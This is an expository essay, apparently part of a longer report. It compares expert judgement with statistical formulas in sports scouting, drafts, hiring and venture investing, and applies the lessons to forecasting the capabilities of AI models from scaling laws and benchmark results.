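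Comparisons of whole lists give scouts a slight advantage. An early review at Baseball Prospectus graded several publications' past prospect lists and found almost no difference. *Baseball America* averaged 3.69 and Baseball Prospectus 3.637, though the figures depended on how the review treated two debatable players. Silver wrote in Baseball Prospectus' *Lies Damned Lies PECOTA Takes on Prospects Introduction* that the 2006 scouting lists had done a little better than PECOTA, particularly on pitchers. Another article in that series found that PECOTA did about as well as the scouts on the very best pitching prospects, but that its misses were bad. Further down the list, it barely distinguished one pitcher from another, which gave the scouts a real advantage. These are small samples, and Baseball Prospectus was grading its own work, although that makes its verdict in favour of the scouts more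 believable.

### Adding the scouts' opinion to the formula

If scouts know things that the statistics leave out, adding their rankings to a statistical model should improve it. The analyst Chris Mitchell tried this with KATOH, a system that projects how many wins a minor leaguer will add in his first six major-league seasons. In FanGraphs' *An Improved KATOH Top-100 List*, he reported that adding a player's *Baseball America* rank made the projections more accurate, though he gave no figures for the gain. Scouts read the statistics, so their rankings overlapped with them, but the rankings also contained information that the statistics lacked. Adding other data helped less, presumably because it overlapped with what the model already had. Fielding statistics hardly helped once the model included a player's position, and pitchers' ground-ball rates added little to the usual pitching numbers.

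Mitchell nevertheless kept a version without the rankings. He wanted KATOH to find players the industry had misjudged, and including the industry's opinion in a model moves its forecasts towards that opinion. So he published both versions and called the one with scouting ranks KATOH+.

The change lowered the rankings of two Phillies prospects, Dylan Cozens and Rhys Hoskins. On statistics alone, Cozens ranked second in baseball in 2016 with a projection of 14.1 wins, and Hoskins ranked 26th with 6.7. KATOH+ ranked them 23rd and 78th. Cozens had hit 40 home runs in Double-A but struck out a lot, and the scouts were right about him. He struck out in 36% of his plate appearances in Triple-A the next year and barely played in the major leagues. But Hoskins became the Phillies' regular first baseman, so the scouts were wrong about him.

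An AI assessor could do as Mitchell did and keep a separate forecast, based only on compute, developer and trend, alongside the combined estimate, so that a surprising test result is still easy to see.

Baseball Prospectus merged its two lists differently, by taking the geometric mean of each player's ranks (the square root of their product). In 2014 PECOTA ranked Joey Gallo 4th, while the scouting writer Jason Parks ranked him 95th. George Springer was 21st on one list and 20th on the other. The geometric mean put Gallo slightly ahead, at 19.5 to Springer's 20.5. An ordinary average would have given 49.5 and 20.5, putting Springer well ahead. The geometric mean gives a better combined rank to players whom one list rates very highly, even if the other doesn't. This is sensible when the aim is to avoid missing someone exceptional, and an assessor screening for dangerous models might want it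 for the same reason.

The two methods disagreed much more about individual players than about clubs. Only 34 names appeared on both the PECOTA and Parks lists in 2014. But when Silver added up the scores of all of each club's prospects in 2007, his ranking of the 30 clubs had a correlation of 0.69 with Goldstein's. Errors about individuals largely cancel out in a total. By the same logic, a forecast of where a leading AI company will be in a year should be more reliable than a forecast for one particular model, although an assessor usually has to decide about the release of one particular model.

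### When signs of promise did better

Statistics did worst on players who had hardly played. PECOTA's 2014 list ranked Kris Bryant 816th and the pitcher Lucas Giolito 3,409th because neither had much of a professional record. Parks ranked them 17th and 13th, and Bryant was the National League's most valuable player two years later. But scouts were much less reliable than these two cases suggest. Parks also ranked Mark Appel 21st, while PECOTA ranked him 1,918th, and Appel pitched in only a handful of major-league games. Parks left Mookie Betts and José Ramírez out of his top 101. PECOTA ranked them 53rd and 96th, and both became stars.

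A formula can also greatly overrate a player with a short record. PECOTA ranked Nunez the 11th-best prospect in baseball after he had a fine half-season at 18 in one of the lowest leagues. A year later he batted .214. KATOH ranked John Schuknecht 86th after about 50 games of Rookie ball, just months after the Angels had drafted him in the 37th round. He then batted .171 one level up, as Mitchell reported in FanGraphs' *The Players KATOH Got Wrong in 2017* (2017). Almost every club had passed on Schuknecht dozens of times, which was better evidence than 50 games. In theory, a formula can handle short records by pulling them strongly towards the average, and Silver flagged players for whom he suspected PECOTA had not done this enough.

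A scout who watches 16-year-olds also can't compare their results, because each plays different opponents, most of whom will never play professionally. Baseball Prospectus' *Baseball Therapy How to Work With Scouting Data* argues that an experienced scout makes up for this by comparing a player with hundreds of others he has watched. Once players reach the minor leagues, statistical models have the advantage, because every league has thousands of recorded games and a formula can correct for the ballpark and the standard of opposition more exactly than anyone can in their head.

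Minor-league statistics are most predictive just below the major leagues. Hart's reputation among scouts had been falling for years because of his long swing, but he had batted .302 with plenty of power in Triple-A, where the standard is close enough to the majors for results to carry over. Silver wrote that a player's statistics start to predict his future better at about 24, when he is usually in Double-A. One scout told Silver that he makes allowances for younger players who are still maturing, but needs to see performance after that age. Good results in Triple-A still did not guarantee later success. Gavin Cecchini batted .325 there at 22, which put him 27th on KATOH's list, but his hitting collapsed when he repeated the level.

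Scouts also tended to recognise some players earlier. Before the 2017 season, other rankings had Rafael Devers between 9th and 22nd, while KATOH had him 46th because his power and contact in Class A were unexceptional. He then batted .300 with far more power in Double-A, and within months KATOH had him sixth, in line with the scouts' earlier view. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal to a club deciding whether to trade a player that winter, or to an AI developer whose safeguards take eight months to build.

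Mitchell chose these cases himself, after a single season, and warned that one year can't show whether a six-year projection is right. He also left out players whom everyone had misjudged, such as Aaron Judge, who hit 52 home runs in 2017. KATOH had ranked Judge 53rd, and the other lists had ranked him between 44th and 145th.

### What hockey clubs gain from their own scouts

Entry drafts are a harder test of judging potential, because clubs choose players who are mostly in their late teens and have never played at the top professional level. In the National Hockey League (NHL), a central service employs nearly 30 scouts and publishes a ranking that is free to every club. Clubs also pay their own scouts. In *You can beat the “market”*, Schuckers and Argeris asked whether the clubs' own scouting was worth having in addition to the free ranking.

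One study followed the 1,049 players drafted by NHL clubs from 1998 to 2002 for seven seasons each. Of these, 54% never played an NHL game. The clubs picked the player who turned out to be the best still available at his position about 14% of the time, while following the central ranking would have done so about 8% of the time. Under a looser standard, which for games played meant finishing within about 108 games of the best available player, the figures were 26% and 14%.

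The clubs' private information nearly doubled their success rate, but they still missed the best player six times out of seven. Schuckers and Argeris valued the improvement at between $1.7 million and $5.2 million per club each year. One club put its annual scouting budget at about $2 million, so its scouts probably paid for themselves. Most of the gain in ice time came between roughly the 40th and 100th picks. The central ranking did better than the clubs over the last 35 picks, perhaps because the clubs were taking more risks.

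One weakness is that clubs decide who plays. A club that used an early pick on a player has a reason to keep playing him, which would make its choices look better when researchers count games or minutes. The study got similar results with a third measure, based on goals, but players also need ice time to affect that measure.

The clubs' opinions are also not independent of the central ranking. Serge Savard, a former general manager of the Montreal Canadiens, recalled that his scouts adjusted their lists when the central ranking came out, for fear of looking bad. The one scout who ignored it was also the only one who rated Luc Robitaille as a first-round choice. The others argued against his rating because he had watched only players in Quebec. Robitaille is now in the Hockey Hall of Fame. Treating each scout's opinion as independent would count the central ranking more than once. The same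 applies to AI forecasters who have all looked at the same trend chart.

Schuckers and Argeris found that no club drafted better than the others. Peter Tingling had reached a similar conclusion in 2011. According to SFU Beedie School of Business' *NHL Draft 2016* (2016), he found that no club consistently picked talent better than random assignment would have. These findings suggest that clubs are about equally skilled, so one with a run of good drafts has probably been lucky. Scouting still has some value, because early picks have much better careers on average than late ones.

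Neither study compares scouts with a statistical model. A University of Waterloo thesis by Alcox comes closer. Alcox trained classifiers, programs that sort players into categories, on statistics and scouting reports from each player's draft year, and they outperformed the clubs' actual selections. The clubs also had statistics and scouting reports, so this result suggests a weakness in how they combined their information rather than a lack of it. But building a classifier after the fact is easier than choosing players on draft day, because the designer can test several versions on drafts whose outcomes are already known.

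### Overconfidence in the American football draft

National Football League (NFL) clubs often trade draft picks with one another, and these trades show how much they value players' promise. In *Overconfidence vs. Market Efficiency in the National Football League*, Massey and Thaler compared the value clubs placed on each pick with the drafted players' later performance and salaries. They concluded that clubs overvalue the top picks.

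The title of the published version, Massey and Thaler's *The Loser's Curse* (2013), refers to the league's worst team, which gets the first pick as a form of help. After subtracting salary, that pick was worth less than the last pick of the first round, which goes to the champions. The Waiter's Pad's *Thaler, Massey, and Losers* (2020) quotes passages on how often early picks fail. Over their first five years, first-round players had more seasons without starting a game than seasons in which they made the Pro Bowl, the league's all-star game. A player had only slightly better than an even chance of outperforming the next one drafted at his position.

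That last figure is close to even odds, but because of range restriction it is compatible with real skill over the draft as a whole. Two players chosen one after the other at the same position have nearly the same predicted value, so even a good forecaster would struggle to tell which will do better. Suppose that clubs' predictions are sound but each player's actual value varies around his predicted value with a standard deviation of 10 points. The higher-rated of two players will then do better 53% of the time if their predicted values differ by 1 point, and 76% of the time if they differ by 10.

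Massey and Thaler argue that clubs give up too much to move up the draft. A club that trades away several later picks to move up a few places is acting as if it could tell apart players ranked close together. Massey and Thaler suggest several psychological reasons for this. Clubs fail to allow for regression to the mean, and they are overconfident in their own judgement. They also assume that rivals share their opinion of a player, so they give up picks to get ahead of clubs that may not want him.

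The fourth reason, the winner's curse, would occur even if every club's estimates were unbiased. If 32 clubs each estimate a player's value with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points, the most optimistic club will be about 20 points too high on average, and that club is the most likely to pay for him. Clubs that share information make more similar errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

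The league's 2011 labour agreement sharply cut the pay of top picks. A first pick who costs less has more value left over after his salary, so the original figures overstate the problem for later drafts. A deeper objection is that clubs may not be trying to maximise average value. If one great quarterback can bring a decade of success, a club could reasonably give up more for a small chance of finding him, even though the typical first pick disappoints. On that view, some of the apparent overpayment is for the chance of a superstar, and judging whether it is excessive requires estimating how much more often the first few picks produce one.

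NFL clubs mostly rank players in roughly the right order, but they treat small differences in promise as large ones. This overconfidence is a mistake in how clubs use signs of promise, whether or not the signs are informative. An AI assessor could make the same mistake by correctly judging which of two laboratories has the better team but being much too sure about the size of the gap.

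## Judgement, formulas and the weight of the team outside sport

Sports records rarely show whether a bad forecast came from poor information or poor use of it. Psychologists have separated the two by giving a person and a formula the same facts about each case.

### Meehl's question

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician's judgement or a fixed formula better combines information about a patient. His question was only about combining the information, which clinicians could still help collect. A formula can include their impressions if they write them down as ratings. Meehl found about 20 studies that made the comparison, and formulas did at least as well as clinicians in almost all of them.

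By 1996 there were 136 such studies. Grove and Meehl reported in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that formulas almost always did as well as human judgement or better. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's estimate that clinicians did better in no more than 5% of the studies. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by Grove and colleagues, is a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) covering health and human behaviour. It found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6 to 16%. In the rest, about half of the total, the two performed similarly.

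The gap was wider in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies. With one possible exception, the experts had at least as much information as the formulas, and often more. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and the outcomes.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
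|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.44 means that the higher-rated of two random applicants is the better worker about 65% of the time, compared with 59% for a correlation of 0.28. Neither method is reliable for a single applicant, but an employer who hires hundreds of people would notice the difference. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because a formula fits the data it came from better than new data. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes but never reversed.

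The near-tie in the last row depends heavily on one sample of 38 students, in which the correlation with later results was 0.74 for faculty members' ratings and 0.54 for the formula. Judgement did better in none of the other 24 samples, and in this one the faculty members had a record of the students' earlier achievement that the formula left out. Without this sample, the average for judgement in the last row would fall from 0.46 to 0.38.

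### Why crude formulas work

Experts lose accuracy mainly by being inconsistent. An assessor might give a lot of weight to past achievements for one candidate and hardly any for the next. Researchers can measure this loss by estimating the average weights behind an expert's past ratings and applying the same weights to every case. This model of the expert usually predicts more accurately than the expert does.

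Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a more extreme test. He and a colleague generated 10,000 formulas for each of several data sets, with weights chosen at random except that each item had to count in the right direction. They also tried giving every item the same weight. The table shows the resulting correlations with the true outcomes.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases |
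|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did better than the judges in every row, partly because the exact weights matter less than people expect. If two assessors use the same two uncorrelated signals, *X* and *Y*, on the same scale, and one counts *X* double while the other counts *Y* double, their totals still have a correlation of 0.80. If the signals have a correlation of 0.5, the totals have a correlation of 0.93.

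Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the data. Dawes says a researcher may need 15 to 20 past cases for each signal before fitted weights beat equal ones. The first row covers 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per score, and fitted weights did clearly better. The grade predictions covered 90 students and ten items, or nine students per item, and equal weights did slightly better.

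How well equal weights work depends on how much the signals overlap. If *M* signals each have a correlation of *r* with the outcome and *q* with one another, their equally weighted total has a correlation with the outcome of:

*R = M·r / √(M + M(M − 1)·q)*

Four signals with an *r* of 0.3 and a *q* of 0.2 together give 0.47, much better than any one alone. To use the formula, the researcher must put the signals on a common scale and know which direction each one points in.

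### What experts add

In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, recording specific features of each biopsy and then rating the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long patients survived, but the recorded features did predict survival once a researcher put them into a formula. The doctors knew which features to look for and could see them, which no formula could have done for them. Their only mistake was in how they combined the features. Scouts' rankings similarly improved a baseball projection when used as inputs.

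Experts can also notice a rare fact that should override a formula. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction. An AI assessor who discovers that a model's tools crashed halfway through a test is in a similar position.

People too often think they have found a "broken leg", an unusual fact that justifies overruling the formula. Kuncel and colleagues cite research showing that experts' insights add almost nothing to a formula's accuracy once it has used the available facts. But that research averages over many ordinary cases, so a few excellent overrides could be hidden among many bad ones. An organisation can test whether overrides help by letting experts overrule the formula, recording their reason each time and checking later whether the expert or the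 formula was right.

Expert judgement is still better than no assessment when no formula is available. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2014) covered 39 studies in which assessors combined several kinds of evidence in their heads, and their recommendations were useful predictors of job performance.

### What start-up investors look for

A start-up resembles an AI developer more closely than a job applicant does. It has a team, a plan and a short record, and investors have to decide whether to fund it before its results are known. According to Lyonnet and Stern (2025), the average venture capital firm considers 200 start-ups for every four it funds.

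Investors say they care most about people. In *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2016) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms, who ranked the management team above the product or technology and thought it had more to do with whether a start-up succeeded or failed. One of the researchers wrote in VentureBeat's *Jockeys trump horses in race to secure VC funding* that 95% of those surveyed called the team an important factor.

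Surveys can't show whether investors act on what they say. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017), in *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, tested this on AngelList, a website that matches investors with start-ups. The researchers randomly varied which facts about a start-up appeared in nearly 17,000 emails to 4,500 investors. The average investor responded strongly to information about the founders, but not to the company's progress or to who else had invested. Only the least experienced investors responded to all three.

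Investors who knew the field responded to the team as strongly as everyone else. If investors cared about the team only because talented people tend to choose good ideas, these investors should have responded less, since they could judge the idea themselves. In an article from Stanford's business school, Bernstein concludes that investors value the founders' ability to carry out the plan. Bernstein and colleagues also argue that investing on this basis is rational. But the experiment measured clicks, so it is much better evidence about what interests investors than about which companies succeed.

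### What predicts a start-up's success

Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009), in *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, followed 50 companies from their early business plans until after they went public. The jockey is the management team and the horse is the business. The companies hardly changed their lines of business, but many of the managers left. They found much the same among all the companies that went public in 2004, and concluded that investors choosing between the two should lean towards the business. According to Chicago Booth's *Bet on the Horse*, they found no case in which investors backed good managers and then substantially changed what the company did.

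This evidence is weaker than it looks. Every company in the study succeeded well enough to go public, so the study had no failures to compare them with. Companies that failed may have had stable businesses too. A founder can also be essential for two years and replaceable after that, once the company owns patents and has working processes. Kaplan himself allowed that brand-new start-ups might be an exception, where little besides the team exists yet.

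Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2020), in *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, came closer to a test of prediction. They asked 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives to rate 537 young ventures from short written summaries, without meeting the founders. The founders never saw the ratings, so a good rating could not encourage them or help them raise money. Even after the researchers accounted for the facts stated in the summaries, the experts could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices. They could not do so in consumer products or software, where it may be harder to judge from a written plan whether customers will want the result.

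*Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) compares team and business most directly. It uses one investment firm's records of more than 8,000 possible deals, including the firm's scores for each start-up's team, market and product. About 30% of all the start-ups later raised at least $1 million from some venture capital firm. The team score best explained which ones did, but it did not explain which raised more than $10 million or succeeded in the long run. The market and product scores explained those outcomes better. Jang and Kaplan take this as a sign that investors give the team too much weight at the start.

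Whether a company raises its first $1 million depends partly on other investors' opinions. If they all admire the same kind of founder, a high team score will predict early funding whether or not such founders build better companies. The money can then help the company succeed, which makes the original judgement look wise. Dawes compares this to a waiter who expects a bad tip from a table, serves it carelessly and gets a bad tip as a result.

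The team may still matter more than these records suggest. They come from a single firm, and if it had already turned away start-ups with weak founders before scoring the rest, range restriction would make the team score look less useful than it was. The scores may also be a poor measure of the team. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025) studied the internal records of a large American start-up accelerator, a programme that trains and funds young companies. Judges disagreed about the same applicants partly because they favoured founders who resembled them. Groups of judges made better choices than individuals, partly because group interviews turned their attention from the founders' traits to the business.

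### The appeal of potential

In *The Preference for Potential*, Tormala, Jia and Norton (2012) found that people often prefer someone with high potential to someone with equally high achievements. In one of their eight experiments, some participants saw a basketball player's excellent statistics from five seasons, while others saw the same statistics as experts' predictions for a newcomer. Participants would have paid the newcomer more, although the veteran was the safer choice. The other experiments covered settings from art to letters of recommendation (Stanford GSB, 2012).

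Tormala and colleagues suggest that an uncertain future holds people's attention, so they think harder about the evidence and, if it is good, end up more impressed. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *A Cross-Cultural Perspective on the Preference for Potential Effect*, found the same preference in China and traced part of it to an assumption that the candidate with potential was younger. The original researchers doubted that potential could make up for a terrible record or outweigh an Olympic medal, according to *The Psychologist*, a British magazine.

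These experiments measured how people reacted to descriptions and did not follow anyone's career, so they do not show how well promise predicts success. They do give a reason to distrust excitement about a promising newcomer. An assessor who feels sure that a new AI laboratory will overtake its rivals could describe its prospects as if they were past results and see whether the confidence remains.

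### Judging AI developers

The most transferable lesson is a procedure in which an assessor asks several specialists to rate a developer separately on a few points, such as staff skill, data quality and access to chips, and then combines the ratings by a fixed rule. This uses the specialists' knowledge while keeping the weights on their ratings the same for every developer.

The team probably deserves most weight when a developer is new. Like Kaplan's new start-ups, a laboratory that has released nothing has little else to show. Once it has released several models, their scores already reflect much of what its staff can do, so adding weight for the team would count the same evidence twice. A later section gives the measured differences between developers.

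A team's reputation can help forecast an AI model's capabilities even if the team is overrated. If famous founders attract billions of dollars, the laboratory can buy more chips and may build a more capable model. This would be a problem for someone studying what makes a good founder, but not for an assessor who only needs to know which models could become dangerous. An assessor who knows how much compute the money bought already has most of this information.

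Fitting the weights is much harder for AI than for hiring. By Dawes's rule, a formula with five signals needs 75 to 100 past cases. Suppose ten developers have released ten models each. That looks like 100 cases, but models from one developer share staff, data and code. Statisticians adjust for this with the formula:

*effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)*

Here *n* is the total number of models, *m* is the number per developer and *ρ* is the correlation between models from the same developer. If *ρ* is 0.6, the 100 models provide about as much information as 16 independent cases, enough to fit one signal. Even 16 is too high, because developers buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so a new method or a chip shortage can affect all of them at once.

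For small samples, Kuncel and colleagues suggest taking weights from earlier research or from a group of experts. Equal weights are another option. But trajectory signals in AI overlap heavily, which limits the gain from combining them. In the earlier example, four signals that each had a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another gave a combined correlation of 0.47. If their correlation with one another is 0.8, the combined correlation is only 0.33, hardly better than one signal.

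Equal weights have another weakness here, because they only produce a ranking and a capability threshold is an absolute level. Dawes defended them for choices such as admitting the best 20 applicants, where only the ranking matters. A formula might rank five developers perfectly without showing whether the top one's next model will be over the threshold. To turn the ranking into a probability, the assessor needs past cases with known results, which are scarce.

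The speed of change in AI also weakens one of the best arguments for formulas. Kuncel and colleagues answer critics who say that hiring formulas go out of date as jobs change. They reply that jobs have changed little over the decades, and that a formula keeps working unless a signal reverses direction, which they say no study has observed. But AI methods change within months, and a signal could plausibly reverse. If developers moved most of their computing power from initial training to later stages, a smaller initial run could become a sign of a stronger model.

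An expert might notice such a change before a formula built on old data could reflect it. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that the expert then change the formula's weights and apply the new formula to every case, instead of going back to judging each one by feel. For AI, the assessor could write down the new weights before the next model's test results arrive, then use those results to check whether the new weights are better than the old ones.

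## Predicting a large model from smaller ones in training experiments

There are few past cases for building a formula to judge AI developers, but a developer can create its own by training a series of small models. The models share one recipe, meaning the same architecture, data mixture and rules for choosing training settings, and differ only in size and amount of training. The developer fits a curve to the results and extends it to a much larger model that hasn't been trained yet. Training the large model later shows whether the forecast was right. With scouts and investors, it was often unclear what made one case differ from the next, but here the experimenter controls the differences.

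### From compute to loss to test score

These curves predict loss best. In pretraining, the initial stage in which a language model learns to predict text, loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%. The usual formula is the scaling law from the first section:

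*loss = E + a·C*<sup>−b</sup>

The irreducible loss, *E*, exists because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss shrinks by the same proportion each time compute, *C*, rises tenfold. If *b* is 0.15, ten times the compute removes 29% of the reducible loss, and 10,000 times the compute removes 75%.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, start from a version with separate terms for the number of parameters *p* and training tokens *d*:

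*loss = E + A/p*<sup>α</sup> *+ B/d*<sup>β</sup>

Compute is proportional to *p* times *d*, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model only by using less data. The best balance between size and data gives the first formula, with *b = αβ/(α + β)*. If *α* and *β* are both 0.3, *b* is 0.15.

Few people outside a laboratory care about loss, so forecasters often add a second step from loss to accuracy on a benchmark. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give the common S-shaped form, which amounts to:

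*accuracy = f + g / (1 + e*<sup>k(L − L₀)</sup>*)*

Here *f* is the score from guessing, *g* is the most a model can gain over guessing, *L₀* is the loss at which it has made half that gain, and *k* sets the steepness. On a test with four options per question, *f* is 25% and *g* is 75%. If *L₀* is 2.0 and *k* is 10, accuracy goes from 25% to 29%, 63% and 96% as loss falls from 2.6 to 2.3, 2.0 and 1.7. Equal drops in loss therefore raise accuracy very little at first and then a lot. In the steep middle of the curve, a loss forecast that is only 0.05 too low makes the accuracy forecast about 9 points too high.

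### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI fitted the loss formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without any partial results from it, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data.

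OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. For this it went straight from compute to the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fitted law was:

*−average log(pass rate) = α·C*<sup>−k</sup>

The company sorted the problems into six groups by how hard smaller models found them, and registered its predictions before training finished. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

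The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems. Small models solve such problems so rarely that researchers cannot estimate a pass rate to extrapolate from. This is a serious gap in assessing dangerous capabilities, because the most worrying tasks are usually those that today's models cannot do.

Extrapolating from smaller models would also have failed on Hindsight Neglect, a task about whether a bet was sensible given what the person knew when making it. Earlier models did worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI published no advance forecasts for professional exams either, though some of the gains were large. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, up from around the bottom 10% for GPT-3.5.

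### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that it calls emergent, meaning that larger models have them and smaller ones do not, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted them. In simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP for the same jump, so the threshold depends on how a model is built and trained as well as on the task.

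Experts also misread these flat stretches. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with about eight times the compute and without the redesign they had proposed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 70% and then 90%, the chance of a fully correct answer goes from 0.1% to 3% and then 35%. A score that gives partial credit would show steady progress. Quanta Magazine reported that when the researchers rescored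 addition problems this way, models got more and more of the digits right as they grew.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and found it incomplete. On six of their tasks, loss improved among small models while accuracy stayed near chance, but they could not use the improvement to predict the size at which accuracy would jump. Jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a cleaner counterexample, a retrieval problem that a model cannot solve at all without a minimum number of layers. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that some jumps remain under smoother scoring because some runs learn the skill while others, identical except for the random seed, do not. Even a good forecast for a single run could therefore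 only be a probability.

Scoring therefore explains some of the jumps, but they still matter to a safety assessor. A software exploit that is 90% correct usually fails, so the all-or-nothing score tracks harm better. The smoother score is more useful as a warning. In the ten-token example, an evaluator who scored individual tokens would notice accuracy rising from 50% to 70% while the model still almost always failed the full task.

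### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

Results on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast even though the tests require no long answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. They started with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. They converted this into the correct answer's share of the probability among the listed options, and then into accuracy, which counts a question as right if the correct option has the largest share.

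At each stage they measured how closely the score on each question followed compute. In a set of school science questions, about 90% had a correlation with compute above 0.75 at the first stage. That share fell to 40% once the score depended on the other answer options, and it was lower still for accuracy.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40% gets a four-option question right if the other three have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has the remaining 60%. Larger models tend to give more probability to both the right and wrong options because they get better at recognising plausible answers. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 1% to 10% while that of a tempting wrong one rises from 0.5% to 20%,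 the model becomes ten times more likely to write the correct answer but now gets the question wrong.

These shifts also don't cancel out over many questions, because whether a shift matters depends on how close that wrong option was to being chosen. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately. They had not shown that this works, and the probability on the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability on the right answer.

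### How often scores follow a smooth curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and sorted them by how scores changed as loss improved. Only 18 (39%) followed the smooth curve that forecasters assume. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend.

Results on the same task could also differ across studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in another that gave models fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar, another case of range restriction, but a trend appeared with a wider range of models.

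The 39% figure probably understates how much a forecaster could predict, because tasks had to closely fit one simple formula to count as regular. A task with a sudden rise counted as irregular even if an S-shaped curve would have described it. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and compare the problem to training neural networks, which was difficult at first but became routine as methods improved.

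### Later studies with better results

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dropped the intermediate step through loss. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted accuracy *Q* directly to compute, after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero:

*−log(Q) = A / C*<sup>α</sup>

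If *α* is 0.2 and a model scores 20%, the law predicts 36% with ten times the compute and 53% with a hundred times. The researchers fitted it to runs of between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across 12 benchmarks the average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on easy science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In a separate comparison, the law, which predicts scores directly from compute, had an average error of 1.5 points. Two methods that first predicted loss and then used it to predict scores had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7. They often fitted the small models' results better, but errors from the first step grew in the second.

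If errors are normally distributed, an average error of 2 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, the same as the chance error in a 400-question test on which a model scores 50%. By the precision rule, an assessor could give such a forecast as much weight as the test.

Forecasts of open-ended answers can extrapolate further but are less exact. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how often the largest model in Pythia, a public family with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, would solve maths problems. Forecasts from compute were reliable only if the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target. The error was then around 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate, so if the true pass rate was 5%, the forecast might be anywhere from 3.7% to 6.7%.

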